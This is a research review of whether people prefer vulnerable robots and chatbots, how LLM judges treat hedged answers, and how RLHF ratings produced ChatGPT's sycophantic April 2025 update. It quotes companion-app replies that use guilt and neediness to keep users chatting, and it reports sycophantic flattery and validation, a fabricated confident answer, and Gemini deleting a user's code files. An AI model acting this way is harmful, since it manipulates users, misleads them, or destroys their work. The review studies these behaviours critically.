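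With about half the students, the robot also talked about its own weaknesses, with lines such as "Sometimes I get lonely. I don't have many friends." The other students heard a neutral fact at the same point: "My computer architecture allows me to run various processes." The researchers separately varied whether the robot moved its arms, changed colour and pulled faces.

In *The Ripple Effects of Vulnerability*, Strohkorb Sebo, Traeger and colleagues (2018) studied robot vulnerability in teams. Thirty-five teams of three people (105 in all) played 30 rounds of a tablet game with a humanoid robot called Echo. Each player built one section of a railway, and if any player failed, the whole team lost the round. The researchers rigged the game so that every player, including Echo, failed twice. They also told the teams that children found the game easy, to make failure more embarrassing.

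Echo commented after each round. In 17 teams it gave facts, such as how many rounds remained, and never admitted its mistakes. In the other 18 it made vulnerable comments, such as "Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round."

Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2020) used the same game in *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, with 51 groups (153 people) and 30 rounds. They added a condition in which the robot said nothing at the end of a round. The two studies are not fully independent because much the same team ran both.

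| Outcome | Study | Vulnerable robot | Neutral robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship with the robot (out of 7) | Martelaro and colleagues | 5.51 | 4.87 |
| Warmth of the robot (out of 9) | Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues | 6.13 | 4.95 |
| Trust in the robot (out of 7) | Martelaro and colleagues | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Talking time per person | Traeger and colleagues | 254 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Psychological safety of the team (out of 7) | Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues | 5.62 | 5.53 |

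All the differences except the last are statistically significant.

### Liking the robot and trusting its ability

The first two rows are good evidence that people liked the vulnerable robots more. The evidence on trust is weaker. Martelaro and colleagues first measured trust with ten questions about the robot's ability, integrity and benevolence, and found no significant effect on any of the three scales. They noticed that students had scored many of the questions near the maximum, leaving little room for a difference. They kept one question from each scale, and the trust scores in the table come from those three.

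Dropping uninformative questions is reasonable, but dropping them after seeing the scores makes a chance finding more likely. The three remaining questions also cover different qualities: technical competence, whether the robot was virtuous, and whether it seemed warm and caring. A student could therefore give the vulnerable robot a higher trust score without thinking it was any better at electronics.

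Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues asked separately about Echo's competence, but they report a result only for warmth. So neither experiment shows that vulnerability makes a robot seem better at its job.

### Talking more and rating the group

The vulnerable robot's largest effect was on conversation between people. In the study by Traeger and colleagues, participants with the vulnerable robot spoke for about twice as long as those with the neutral one. They spent a total of 178 minutes talking to their human teammates and 24 talking to the robot.

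The vulnerable comments probably encouraged conversation, since groups with a neutral robot talked about as much as groups with a silent one. Without the silent groups for comparison, the neutral robot might have seemed to discourage conversation by repeatedly announcing the score. One participant in the 2018 study did complain that the robot's updates "really stressed me out".

In the 2018 study, people with the vulnerable robot were also more likely to explain their own mistakes to the team (71% of the time, against 51%), console a teammate and laugh together. However, the researchers compared 16 behaviours towards teammates, and none of these three differences would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The paper gives the same odds ratio and p-value for explaining and consoling, although consoling rose only from 13% to 20%, so one of those results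 may be a copying error.

Talking more did not necessarily make people feel safer. In the 2018 study, psychological safety, people's belief that they can admit a mistake without the group condemning them, was almost the same in both conditions. In the 2020 study, people with the vulnerable robot described their groups as more positive and more fun than other participants did, but no more supportive.

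### Jokes and soccer stories

Some of what the researchers called vulnerability had little to do with weakness. Both team experiments included jokes and personal stories because the researchers reasoned that telling a joke risks embarrassment and telling a story reveals something personal. One joke was about a train that chews gum, and one "personal story" was closer to a boast, with Echo comparing the team's chances to its own soccer team's undefeated season.

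Participants noticed the difference between the vulnerable and neutral versions of the robot, Echo. When Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues asked whether Echo had told personal stories, the average rating was 6.44 out of 7 for the vulnerable version and 1.65 for the neutral one. The gap for self-disclosure was smaller (5.19 against 2.29). Several participants praised the jokes for easing the tension, so a robot that joked but never admitted a weakness might have done just as well.

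Traeger and colleagues checked their wording with 210 online judges, who saw one vulnerable and one neutral line and said which showed more vulnerability. The judges picked the intended line nearly three times out of four. This confirms that the two sets of comments differed in vulnerability, but not that the difference made people talk.

The robot tutor is a cleaner test because its lines contained no jokes. But they expressed emotion as well as weakness, and Martelaro and colleagues acknowledge that the emotion could have produced the effect. Comparing "I get lonely" with a cheerful line such as "I love building circuits" would help separate the effects of emotion and weakness.

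### Robot performance and trust

*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) can seem to contradict these experiments. It combined 36 results from 21 studies and concluded that studies of robot performance were the most likely to show gains in trust.

In this paper, "vulnerability" means the user's exposure to risk, not a robot's display of weakness. The researchers sorted the studies into four kinds of situation and estimated the average gain in trust, in standard deviations, for each.

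| What puts the user at risk | Average gain in trust |
|---|---|
| Relying on a robot that may not be competent | 0.49 |
| Giving a robot personal information | 0.26 |
| Playing a game for money | 0.26 |
| Being close to a large, heavy robot | 0.13 |

Only the first gain differed significantly from zero, but the four gains did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.53), so the analysis doesn't establish that performance matters more than the rest. Many of the studies in the first row varied things such as the robot's voice or gaze rather than its performance.

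The first row includes the 2018 experiment with Echo. McKenna and colleagues record a gain of 0.81 from Echo's vulnerable comments, well above the average for that row. The published warmth ratings give exactly this figure, so the researchers appear to have counted warmth as trust in their meta-analysis. The robot tutor's vulnerable lines, in the second row, also had an above-average effect (0.64).

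Earlier work that Martelaro and colleagues cite provides better evidence that competence matters. A meta-analysis found that a robot's performance influenced trust more than anything else, and in an experiment people trusted a faulty robot less than one that made no errors. A robot may become more likeable by talking about its worries, but this probably won't make up for bad work.

### Chatbots that disclose feelings or admit mistakes

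Chatbots have no face or body, and many people use them alone, so findings from robot teams may not carry over. The closest equivalent is self-disclosure, in which a chatbot makes personal statements about itself. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reviews experiments on this. Users revealed more about themselves to a chatbot that disclosed something first than to one that disclosed nothing. They were also more satisfied with the chatbot that disclosed something and more willing to use it again.

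These benefits depended on whether the disclosure was relevant and seemed appropriate. A chatbot's remark about feeling overwhelmed might suit a conversation about exam stress but would probably annoy someone asking why a loop skips the last item.

Self-disclosure also doesn't have to involve weakness. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025), researchers instructed a model to win another model's trust by disclosing things about itself. One sample line is about feeling overwhelmed, and another is about enjoying reading. People who prefer chatbots that talk about themselves therefore don't necessarily prefer fragile ones.

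Admitting a mistake is a more practical kind of vulnerability, because the user needs to know about the error. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) draws on research into human relationships, which finds that trust can survive a breach if the repair suits the situation, and can sometimes grow deeper. It also cites evidence that chatbots damage trust when they don't explain an error, and that users can interpret silence after an error as withdrawal.

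Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a robot more when it blamed itself than when it blamed its human partner or the whole team. But this could be just because people dislike unfair blame.

### Needy companion apps

Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. Some of their chatbots act hurt when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six of these apps by having GPT-4o play the user for four messages and then sending a goodbye. Across five of them, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. About a fifth of these implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced none.

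The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,161 adults, who each chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. At the end, each participant sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
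| Neediness: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Mild protest: "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A hint that Jessie had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

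The needy reply kept people longer than the polite farewell, but it was the least effective of the five tactics. It also did no better than the mild protest, which expressed disappointment without claiming any need. These results offer little evidence that a chatbot's neediness is especially effective at keeping people in a conversation.

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt when they read the reply, to see which emotions could explain the extra chatting. Anger helped to explain the extra messages, and curiosity explained much of the hint's success. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra chatting for any tactic. The needy reply seems to have reduced curiosity, which would have shortened the conversation.

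The researchers also read a sample of conversations in which participants had kept writing. After the needy reply, 54% answered politely and 21% pushed back, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". After the mild protest, 55% answered politely and only 6% pushed back. The needy reply therefore seems to have provoked more resistance without making people more polite.

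In a later experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would leave the app or criticise it to others. Needy and coercive wording had the worst effects. A company that took longer conversations as a sign of satisfaction would misread these users.

The needy message arrived just as people were trying to leave, so they may have objected more to being held back than to the display of need. People might respond more kindly to a companion that mentioned feeling lonely in the middle of a conversation, without asking for anything.

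### Models that berate themselves

The best-known case of a chatbot expressing distress is Gemini's series of self-loathing replies. Users reported them between June and early August 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173*. In one case, Engadget reported, Gemini told a programmer that it could no longer be trusted, then deleted the code files it had created.

Public reactions varied. Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, reported that the Reddit user who posted one of the outputs wrote "I am actually terrified", while others joked or debated AI welfare. In *Self-loathing AI*, the blogger John D. Cook (2025) called the story "hilarious".

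We can't tell from these reactions how users would rate such an answer. The reactions come from people who chose to comment on a strange screenshot, and many had no stake in the task. The programmers who did may have been more upset about the broken code than about Gemini's tone. Nobody in these reports compared a distressed reply with a calm one that contained the same work.

Ordinary preference data may also contain few examples of distressed replies. In *Gemma Needs Help*, the distress built up as a user kept rejecting the model's answers. The average frustration score for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and a score of 5 or more counts as high negative emotion. Raters who compare single replies to a fresh prompt would rarely see this behaviour, so their votes would do little to encourage or discourage it.

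Models can also produce accounts of distress when prompted. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) assigned ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini the role of a therapy client and asked them standard questions about their past, relationships and fears. Grok and especially Gemini gave consistent accounts of their training as painful, and described shame over mistakes and fear of being replaced. Claude refused to play the client.

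Khadangi and colleagues argue that these answers go beyond role-play, though they don't claim that the models feel anything. But the researchers had assigned the roles and repeatedly offered reassurance, and the format of the questions affected the results. When ChatGPT and Grok received a whole psychiatric questionnaire at once instead of one question at a time, they often named the test and gave answers that indicated few or no symptoms.

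The more important limit for judging what people prefer is that this study measured models and had no users rate them. It shows that some chatbots can produce convincing accounts of suffering, but not whether users would find those accounts endearing, disturbing or tiresome.

### Why people might like a vulnerable machine

One possible reason is *reciprocal disclosure*, the tendency to reveal something personal after someone else has. This could make a conversation feel closer. It's the explanation researchers have tested most directly with chatbots, although several of those experiments predate ChatGPT.

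The robot tutor study only partly supports this. Students did not report disclosing more to the vulnerable robot, but in the transcripts, 16 of the 31 who used it made a personal, emotional disclosure, compared with 9 of the 30 who used the neutral one. That difference is suggestive but, by a rough calculation, not statistically significant. Martelaro and colleagues noticed that some students opened up while others gave curt replies, perhaps because the robot had become too intimate too soon.

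Another candidate is the *pratfall effect*, in which a blunder makes a highly competent person more likeable. Elliot Aronson and colleagues named it in 1966, after playing students recordings of a quiz contestant who spilled coffee on himself in some versions. The spill made an excellent contestant more attractive and a mediocre one less so. If the effect applies to AI, an occasional mistake should make a strong model more likeable and a weak one less so.

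The robot experiments don't test the pratfall effect. Echo made the same two mistakes in the vulnerable and neutral conditions, so that experiment compared what it said about them, and the robot tutor's script contained no blunders. A proper test would vary both how capable the machine is and whether it blunders. None of the chatbot experiments did this, so applying the pratfall effect to language models is still only an analogy.

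People may also want to care for something weak. Some students reassured the robot tutor when it talked about its embarrassment, and one of Jessie's users told it, "You have been more than enough". The experiment with Jessie partly tested this explanation with a language model and did not support it. If concern for the chatbot had kept people talking, guilt should have helped to explain the extra messages, and the needy reply should have drawn more politeness than the mild protest, but neither happened. De Freitas and colleagues point out, though, that guilt usually requires an established relationship, and these participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has used the same companion for a year might respond differently.

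A machine that admits weakness may seem less threatening. Students in the vulnerable conditions often said they trusted the robot tutor because it had no reason to judge them or gossip. In the 2018 team experiment, one participant described the neutral robot as "sometimes judgmental", although it only reported results.

But groups with the silent robot, which made no comment on their results, talked no more than groups with the neutral one. This suggests that fear of judgment was not the main thing keeping groups quiet, although the silent robot might still have seemed to be watching them. None of the three robot experiments measured how threatened people felt, and the chatbot experiments don't test this explanation either. Fear of judgment may matter more with language models than with a small robot that plays a railway game, because a user who has just shown a chatbot some broken code could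 reasonably feel that it is judging their work.

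## How automated judges rate the same qualities

In several experiments, LLM judges marked down correct answers for hedging, sometimes severely. The penalty varied widely with the judge, the wording of the hedge and whether the judge saw one answer or two. Researchers have studied how judges treat hedging much more closely than how they treat deference or a humble tone.

### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

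A *pointwise* judge scores a single answer or labels it correct or incorrect, while a *pairwise* judge picks one of two answers. A slight preference for firm wording can have no visible effect on pointwise results and still decide every pairwise comparison.

Suppose a judge gives up to 10 points for content, adds 0.1 for firm wording and passes anything above 5. The firm and hedged answers about the faulty loop recommend the same fix, so each earns 9 for content. The firm answer gets 9.1, the hedged one gets 9.0, and both pass. Researchers who counted passes would find no bias. But if the judge has to pick one of the two, the firm answer wins every time. A firm answer with content worth only 2 would still lose to the hedged one, 2.1 to 9.0.

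A lopsided win rate shows that a preference is consistent, but the preference may still be weak. In the Bradley-Terry formula, which allows for variation in raters' choices, an answer that scores 0.1 higher than another wins only about 52% of comparisons. A judge that never varies would pick the higher-scoring answer every time.

In pointwise judging, the bonus can also determine whether an answer close to the pass mark passes. An answer whose content scores 4.95 passes if it is worded firmly but not if it hedges.

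### Hedged facts in four languages

Datta and Baitalik (2026) found almost exactly this pattern in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*. They gave each of 320 short factual questions a correct and an incorrect answer. They then put every answer into an assertive form and a hedged form, which added a phrase such as "I think" or "probably", in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). The resulting test set, PolyJudge-Uncertain, has 5,120 items. They gave the judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4o-mini, the correct answer alongside each answer it judged.

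Datta and Baitalik's pilot used only 80 items, from five questions. The judge accepted 95% of the correct assertive answers (19 of 20) and 60% of the correct hedged ones (12 of 20). When the researchers reviewed the errors, they found that some of the wording was unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi, so the judge could have misread it. They simplified the templates and added automatic checks for faulty items.

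The penalty disappeared on the full set. The judge accepted 99.84% of correct assertive answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones. Seven of its ten mistakes arose because the test set counted "Luna" as a wrong answer for the Moon. The repaired templates may not explain the whole change, because the full set also had 64 times as many questions as the pilot. The pilot had only five questions, so a single awkward one could have affected several of its 20 hedged answers.

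The pairwise results were very different. The judge had to choose the more correct answer or declare a tie.

| Pair | Assertive wins | Hedged wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were correct, the judge chose the assertive one in 99.7% of cases. It could have declared ties, as it did for most pairs of wrong answers. But assertive wording almost never led it to choose a wrong answer over a correct one. Likewise, the 0.1-point bonus in the example above is enough to decide between two good answers, but not enough for a bad answer to beat a good one.

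### What the preference for firm answers means

Hedging on a well-known fact is a small fault, since "I think Paris is the capital of France" expresses less confidence than is warranted. The judge was given the correct answer, so every hedge on a correct answer looked unnecessary. If the judge had been asked which answer was better, the assertive one would have been a reasonable choice.

The judge was asked which answer was more correct. The two were equally correct, so it let wording influence a decision that should have depended only on content. This is a flaw, but it doesn't show that the judge rewards false confidence. To show that, researchers would need questions with thin or conflicting evidence, where the hedged answer is better calibrated, and PolyJudge-Uncertain has none.

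Datta and Baitalik draw a similarly narrow conclusion. They point out that an assertive answer may look more like the short reference answer, and they don't claim a general bias against hedging. They tested only one judge with one prompt, and they didn't ask people to choose between the same answers. People forced to choose might also have preferred the assertive answer.

Even a narrow preference can matter when developers compare two strong models. If both usually answer correctly, many comparisons will be between two correct answers, and the models' ranking could then depend on wording.

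### Stronger hedges and other judges

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* that some automated judges are unfair to hedged answers even when they see one answer at a time. Their test set, EMBER, adds common expressions of certainty and uncertainty to existing answers without changing whether the answers are correct.

In the pointwise test, judges saw a question, a reference answer and one reply. In the pairwise test, they saw an instruction and two replies, and had to pick the correct reply. The table shows how often five judges got it right when the correct answer was plain and when it contained a hedge. The pointwise figures are for correct answers written by GPT-4. In the pairwise test, the wrong answer was always plain.

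| Judge | Pointwise, plain | Pointwise, hedged | Pairwise, plain | Pairwise, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Hedging the correct answer lowered every judge's accuracy in the pairwise test, and the smallest judge, Llama 3 8B, chose the wrong answer more often than the right one. In the pointwise test, GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the correct hedged answers, but GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more hedged correct answers than plain ones. On another set of correct answers, from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, hedging lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 19 on the first set.

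The wording of the hedges may explain why GPT-4o penalised them in EMBER when GPT-4o-mini did not in PolyJudge-Uncertain. One of EMBER's answers begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gives one. A strict judge could score that as a refusal to commit, which is much less likely with "I think" or "probably". The two studies also used different judges, so wording is only one possible reason.

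Another difference between the pairwise tests is that GPT-4o-mini had a reference answer when it compared two replies, while EMBER's judges had to work out for themselves which reply was correct. A judge that can't check an answer may reasonably be more suspicious of one that begins "I'm not sure", since Zhou and colleagues found that models' hedged answers were less often correct than their confident ones.

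That excuse doesn't apply to the pointwise test, where the judges had the reference answer. Most of them were still more likely to reject an answer when it was hedged, whether it was right or wrong. Llama 3 8B correctly rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 87.2% when they were hedged, but hedging also made it much worse at recognising correct answers.

Lee and colleagues also showed that hedging could change a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. When they added hedges only to GPT-4o's answers, it won 22.8%. The same judge had lost only three points to hedging in the pointwise test above. Real models would rarely differ this much in how often they hedge.

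All five judges are from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges may be less sensitive to hedges, since larger models generally changed their verdicts less often. But GPT-4o's pointwise result shows that a capable model can still have a large bias.

### Judges told that a user prefers humble answers

If judges favour firm answers by default, developers could try telling them what a particular user likes. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EVALUESTEER* with four LLM judges and two reward models. Each simulated user had about 200 value statements drawn from an international survey and four style preferences. Some preferred "humble, tentative responses that acknowledge uncertainty and limitations", while others preferred confident ones. The judges then chose between pairs of answers that differed in values, style or both.

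Given a user's full profile, even the best judge chose the right answer less than 75% of the time. Given only the relevant preferences, accuracy exceeded 99%, partly because the researchers had kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 always chose correctly from those preferences. Since the task was possible with the relevant preferences alone, the lower figure suggests that the judges had trouble working out which parts of a long profile mattered.

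The published breakdown by style combines users who wanted humble answers with users who wanted confident ones, so we can't tell whether the first group got worse results. The overall figure also includes pairs in which the correct choice depended on the user's values, so it doesn't measure how well judges follow a request for humility.

The judges did give weight to stylistic preferences, perhaps too much. In some pairs, one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style. Without instructions on which should count for more, the judges favoured style by an average of about 33 percentage points. Someone who asked for humble answers could therefore get one that sounded tentative but argued for values they rejected.

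Ghate and colleagues also looked at what judges preferred without any profile. In their results, they report a preference for confident wording specifically in GPT-4.1 Mini, but in their discussion they attribute a preference for long and confident answers to five of the six models, so the narrower claim is safer. The judges also tended to favour cold, formal answers over warm ones, which could put a tactful answer at a disadvantage.

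The confidence comparison may miss part of any bias against hedging because it included no plainly stated answers. The instructions for the confident answers called for words such as "certainly" and "without doubt", and the tentative versions used words such as "perhaps". Most of EMBER's judges liked plain statements best, then expressions of certainty, then hedges, and so did the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested. A judge with this pattern could show only a modest preference for "certainly" over "perhaps" and a much larger one for a plain statement over either.

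### Vague answers

A vague answer can sound completely confident, even though vagueness is easy to confuse with hedging. "Loops can fail for many reasons, including boundaries, data types and memory" contains no hedge, but it doesn't tell the user what is wrong with their loop. A judge could still rate it higher than "I think the loop may skip the last item" because it sounds surer and lists more possible causes.

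*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in reward models and other preference models, includes prompts for making answers vague or precise. With one, a model rewrites a response as a broad overview that mentions many aspects without explaining any in detail. With another, it makes the vague version precise again by going deeper into the most relevant aspect, while keeping roughly the same length.

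Matching the length is important because most of the judges in *EVALUESTEER* favoured longer answers. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favoured concise ones. If the vague answer were also the longer one, length alone could make one judge appear to favour vagueness and another appear to penalise it.

### How judges compare with people

Lee and colleagues gave people the same pointwise task as the judges, with the reference answer provided. Nine people each assessed 100 answers, with three people assigned to each version of the wording. They judged plain answers correctly 87.3% of the time and hedged ones 87.0%. GPT-4o's accuracy across all the pointwise items, correct and incorrect, fell by about 10 points when the answers were hedged. The human sample is too small to rule out a drop of a few points, but hedging seems to have affected people much less than GPT-4o.

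These participants were checking answers against a key rather than saying which they liked. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study had no key, and they mistook cautious replies for less accurate ones. People may therefore rely on hedges to judge accuracy only when they can't easily check an answer.

Automated judges aren't always harsher than people either. In Li and colleagues' analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 Turbo penalised admissions of limits less consistently than users did. A version of GPT-4 Turbo also penalised hedges the least in EMBER's pointwise test. Developers who replaced users with GPT-4 Turbo might penalise admissions of uncertainty less than the users would, while those who chose Llama 3 8B could penalise them far more.

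A judge can only reward or penalise a quality it recognises. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how people and three newer judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) described the same models. The judges rated 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. Contreras then averaged the ratings for each model and measured how closely the judges' averages matched people's.

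| Quality | Correlation between people and judges |
|---|---|
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, confident, opinionated) | 0.55 |
| Deference (stays within the request, withholds judgment) | 0.25 |

People and automated judges agreed fairly well about which models were guarded or bold. They agreed much less about deference, where the correlation was not statistically distinguishable from zero. "Deference" here is closer to leaving the decision to the user than to giving way on a fact.

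The judges' weak agreement with people on deference may be partly due to inconsistent human ratings, which had a reliability of only 0.31, compared with 0.62 for guardedness. By a rough calculation, correcting for that inconsistency would raise the correlation for deference to about 0.45. People may find it hard to tell whether a model is respecting their choice or just avoiding an opinion, which would make their ratings a poor standard for checking a judge.

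## How ratings shape the way models speak

A developer who trains a chatbot on people's ratings can turn a modest preference for one way of speaking into a strong habit. How strong it becomes depends partly on the raters and partly on settings the developer chooses. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and the company partly blamed user feedback. But ratings alone don't determine how a model behaves. In a September 2026 test of 60 models, the newer ones gave in to users less often than the older ones.

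### From a preference to a habit

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to raters' paired choices and then train the chatbot to earn a higher reward. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which they have already trained on good example replies. The training looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the chatbot's probabilities for different replies depart from the starting model's. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the ideal solution for any one reply:

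new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels out when we compare two replies, A and B:

new odds of A over B = starting odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

In Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues' first experiment, 69.6% of choices favoured the confident falsehood over the admission of ignorance. If people choose style A over style B at the same rate, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.696/0.304), or about 0.83. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.83/β).

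| β | Odds of A over B multiplied by | Final share of A, starting from 50% | Final share of A, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 70% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 84% | 37% |
| 0.1 | about 4,000 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

At β = 1, a model that began with an even split ends up using the two styles in the same proportions as the raters chose them. With a weaker penalty, it uses the more popular style more often than the raters chose it. At β = 0.1, it almost never uses style B, although 30% of the choices favoured it.

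This idealised illustration assumes that the two replies differ only in style, that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, a reward model also scores content, and it can exaggerate what raters prefer. The one that Zhou and colleagues tested may have done this with hedging. It scored plain openings 5.89 points higher than hedged ones, which even at β = 1 would multiply the odds of a plain opening by about 360.

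Training harder against a flawed reward model can also make replies worse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe simulations by Gao and colleagues in which a second, larger reward model stood in for the true quality of the replies. The training reward kept rising after the second model's scores began to fall.

### Confident about facts, yielding about opinions

The same training can produce a model that states facts too confidently and also defers too easily to the user's opinions. This is possible because a reward model scores a reply together with its prompt, so it can give high scores to different behaviour in different situations.

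When a user asks a factual question without suggesting an answer, raters tend to prefer a definite reply to an admission of ignorance. They may also miss mistakes in the definite reply, as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study did with assertive replies. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that when a prompt included the user's own view, raters were more likely to choose replies that matched it. A reward model trained on both kinds of choice can learn to reward definite answers to open questions and agreement with stated opinions.

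In the example of the faulty loop, "Yes, your code is right" satisfies both preferences because it defers to the user in confident language.

Models can also show the two tendencies one after the other in a single conversation. Kumaran and colleagues found that models were overconfident in their first answers but overreacted when someone contradicted them, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026). We would expect this pattern if training had rewarded both behaviours, but it doesn't show that ratings caused either one.

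DeVilling's *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes the much stronger claim that this kind of training leaves models structurally indifferent to truth, because raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone. In one of its examples, a chatbot gave the exact time in Tokyo, then apologised and withdrew the answer after the user pointed out that it had no access to real-time data. The original answer was a confident fabrication, but withdrawing it wasn't deference in the sense used here, because the user had given a good reason to change it.

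DeVilling presents no new data, and his claim that the training includes no reward for truth is too sweeping. OpenAI, for example, lists correctness among the things it considers when it chooses rewards. Raters also reward truth whenever they notice an error and choose the other reply. His argument is more convincing if limited to claims that raters can't or don't check, where their choices don't train the model to favor a true answer over a plausible one.

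### Whether strained raters favour validation

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest another way ratings might push models toward validation. Some annotators work under pressure and read distressing material for long periods. That strain might lead them to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, even if they would have chosen differently when less strained.

This hypothesis is untested. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data showing that such strain affects people who compare chatbot replies, or that it has influenced any particular model.

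Their calculation does show why a small effect could matter. If strain affects a fraction f of choices and raises the preference for a validating reply by δ in those choices, the overall preference rises by f × δ. For example, if strain affects 20% of choices and adds 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, a reward gap of about 0.12. At β = 0.1, this gap would multiply the odds of the validating reply by 3.3 and raise its share from 50% to 77%.

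Collecting more ratings under the same conditions wouldn't remove the bias, because it always shifts ratings in the same direction. Developers who keep records of what each annotator has read could check whether preferences change during a shift or after a run of distressing prompts. Outsiders can test only the resulting models. If the hypothesis is right, the extra validation should appear mostly in replies to distressed users, whereas a general preference for warmth should affect replies to neutral questions too. But extra validation mostly for distressed users could also have another cause, such as a company's decision to make its chatbot emotionally engaging.

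### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. By 27 April, the company had seen enough problems with the update to change the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI described GPT‑4o's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account published on 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

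OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.5 points below a candid one, while the thumbs signal scores it 1 point above. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 10%, the candid reply leads by 0.35 points. If the weights shift to 60% and 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.1 points, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

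A thumbs-up usually comes from the person whose plan or opinion the model has just assessed, not from a paid annotator. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, these users rated an AI higher when it took their side.

The problem got through several checks. Results from OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and so did those from an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. Among other changes, it promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good.

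This is unusually direct evidence, because OpenAI itself says that user approval probably helped push a widely used model toward agreement. But the company called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so we can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The episode also doesn't show that users as a group wanted flattery, since user feedback after the release helped alert the company to the problem.

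### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already listed honesty and transparency among its principles and explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI says it starts from this document when shaping a model's behaviour, so the April update shows how far a model can depart from its written instructions. OpenAI concluded that, besides stating its goals, it needed strong tests of whether models meet them.

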